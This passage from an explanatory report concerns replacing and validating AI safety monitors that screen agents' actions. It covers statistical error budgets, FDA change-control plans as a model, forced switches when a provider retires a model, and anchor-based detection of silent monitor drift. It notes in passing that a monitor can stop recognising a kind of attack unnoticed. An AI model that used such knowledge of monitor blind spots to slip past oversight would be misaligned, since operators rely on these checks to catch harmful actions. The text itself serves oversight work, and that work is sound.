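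The error limits in this kind of procedure also require the data to keep coming from the same distribution, as *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out. Feng and colleagues simulated updates that were worse on average but temporarily better. Their procedure accepted some of them, and average sensitivity was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for never updating.

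### One error budget for all replacements

The risk that an unacceptable successor passes by luck also builds up over the years. If an operator tested ten unacceptable successors, each at the 5% level, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The operator can limit this risk by dividing one error budget among the replacements. For a total of 5% over five replacements, it could test each at the 1% level, but it would need to increase the number of dangerous cases by about 60% to give a good successor the same chance of passing.

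If nobody knows how many replacements there will be, the budget has to last indefinitely. DISCERN, the procedure in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, extends its guarantee to an unlimited series of updates from a single budget. Feng and colleagues instead limit the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window, for example to 0.2 over 15 rounds. Each test uses part of the budget, and that part becomes available again when the test leaves the window. Without a window, the budget would shrink until almost no update could pass.

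An error budget covers only successors that are worse than the margin allows. Repeated losses within the margin can still add up, so the operator still needs the frozen records. Feng and colleagues also doubt that an automatic procedure can keep errors low forever and still approve good updates quickly. They suggest a full review by experts every couple of years, with automatic tests in between.

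### What medical regulators require in advance

Manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices can submit a plan for future updates with their application for the device. If the FDA agrees to the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application for each. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact.

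*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also covers when a change still needs a new application. According to StarFish Medical, a consultancy, the FDA presumes a new application is needed if the plan doesn't list the change or the manufacturer can't follow the agreed protocol. StarFish Medical also describes an example from the guidance that closely resembles a safety monitor. Software in an intensive care unit monitors patients' vital signs and raises an alarm when someone becomes unstable. In this example, the plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays within a non-inferiority margin fixed in advance.

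An operator could write a similar plan for its monitor. The plan might allow a switch to any model from two named providers, with a new threshold, if the successor passes tests with margins of 5 points for sensitivity and 2 points for false alarms. Changes to the written policy or to the part of the agent's record that the monitor reads would fall outside the plan and need a full review. The operator should also specify which monitor successors are compared with. If it is always the latest one, the plan permits the same gradual decline as before.

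A device manufacturer has to convince a regulator to accept its plan, whereas most operators would approve their own. Operators can get some of the protection a regulator provides by having someone outside the monitoring team approve the plan and check that each replacement followed it. Medical regulators elsewhere may adopt such plans too. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of regulators has finalised a document on how to adopt them.

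### When the provider retires the incumbent

A change control plan works best when the manufacturer chooses the change. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that when a device is built on another company's model, that company may change the model. The FDA has not yet settled how to handle this. Its August discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is neither draft nor final guidance. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and evaluate such changes, and is considering requirements that range from internal documentation to approval before the change takes effect. Model developers might also give the FDA confidential information about their models, which device manufacturers could refer to in their applications.

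Once the incumbent model is retired, the operator of a monitor can't keep it if a successor fails the test. The operator then has to choose between using one of the available successors, possibly with extra safeguards, and running no monitor. At a cost ratio of 20, running no monitor in the example would give a weighted error total of 4,000 for the 200 dangerous actions, compared with 1,144 for Successor A and 680 for Successor B. Successor A would therefore be far better than no monitor, even though it fails the non-inferiority test badly.

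If only a weak successor is available, the operator can lower its threshold or combine it with a second monitor. The operator can also restrict what the agents may do, for example by requiring a person to approve any deletion of production data until a better monitor is ready. An open-weight model that the operator has already tested is a useful reserve, because no provider can withdraw it.

Most of the preparation has to happen before the incumbent's retirement date. The operator should run the incumbent on every labelled case, including newly collected ones, while the model is still available, because the operator can't make a frozen record of its outputs afterwards.

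A forced switch also shouldn't lower the standard for later replacements. If the operator has to accept A, whose sensitivity is 76%, it should record the decision as a temporary exception and compare the next candidate with the old incumbent's 85%. Otherwise a single retirement would cause as much lasting damage as four or five small losses.

In its paper, the FDA also asks whether regulators could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026) writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the agency has suggested this before but has been reluctant to do it. If a model's retirement date forces an operator to accept more uncertainty before switching, the operator should review more of the successor's cleared cases during the first weeks.

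### Telling a changed monitor from changed traffic

Suppose that, a month after the switch, the share of flagged actions has risen by half. The agents may be behaving worse, users may be giving them riskier tasks, or the provider may have changed the monitor's model without announcing it. Lenz points out that current FDA rules require renewed checks after a design change, although generative AI may drift without any distinct modification.

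Li's method can distinguish these causes by having the judge rescore a fixed set of human-labelled items, called anchors. One alarm goes off when scores on new material fall. A second goes off when the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels on the anchors changes, which only a change in the judge can cause.

A change in the judge can also set off the first alarm, sometimes before it sets off the anchor alarm. Li's rule therefore includes a set waiting period after the first alarm. If the anchor alarm goes off within that period, the rule attributes the change to the judge, and otherwise to the product. If both have changed, the rule still attributes the change to the judge, because a team has to correct the judge before it can trust the judge's scores of the product.

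How well this works depends on how many anchors there are and how often the judge rescores them. Li tested it on the switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, using chatbot answers and summaries:

| Anchors | Rescoring rate | Switch detected, chatbot answers | Switch detected, summaries |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 50 | One per 20 new items | 7% | 7% |
| 150 | One per 8 new items | 62% | 38% |
| 200 | One per 5 new items | 100% | 83% |

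Li also made a judge stricter by changing its instructions. With 200 anchors and a waiting period of 50 items, the rule wrongly attributed the change to the product in 29 of 120 runs on chatbot answers. Extending the period to 300 items reduced these errors from 29 to 10 on chatbot answers and from 5 to zero on summaries. The longer wait delayed the verdict but did not cause more false alarms or missed changes.

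Teams often repeat an ordinary significance test every time a new score arrives. On the chatbot answers, this raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. Li's method, which like DISCERN accounts for continuous checking, raised false alarms in about 3% of those runs.

In the runs with 200 anchors on chatbot answers, detection typically took about 500 new items, or 100 rescored anchors. For a monitor that reads 10,000 actions a day, 100 extra readings would add only about 1% to the cost. But Li's method tracks average scores, which may hardly move if a monitor stops recognising one kind of attack. The anchors should therefore include dangerous cases from every category of harm, especially ones that score near the threshold, and the operator should check the monitor's verdicts on them as well as the average score.

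If results on the anchors show that the monitor has changed, the operator should treat the change as a replacement it didn't choose and compare the new verdicts with the frozen records. If those results are stable, the cause is probably in the traffic. The monitor may still be missing attacks unlike any of the anchors, so reviewers should keep reading a random sample of the actions it clears.
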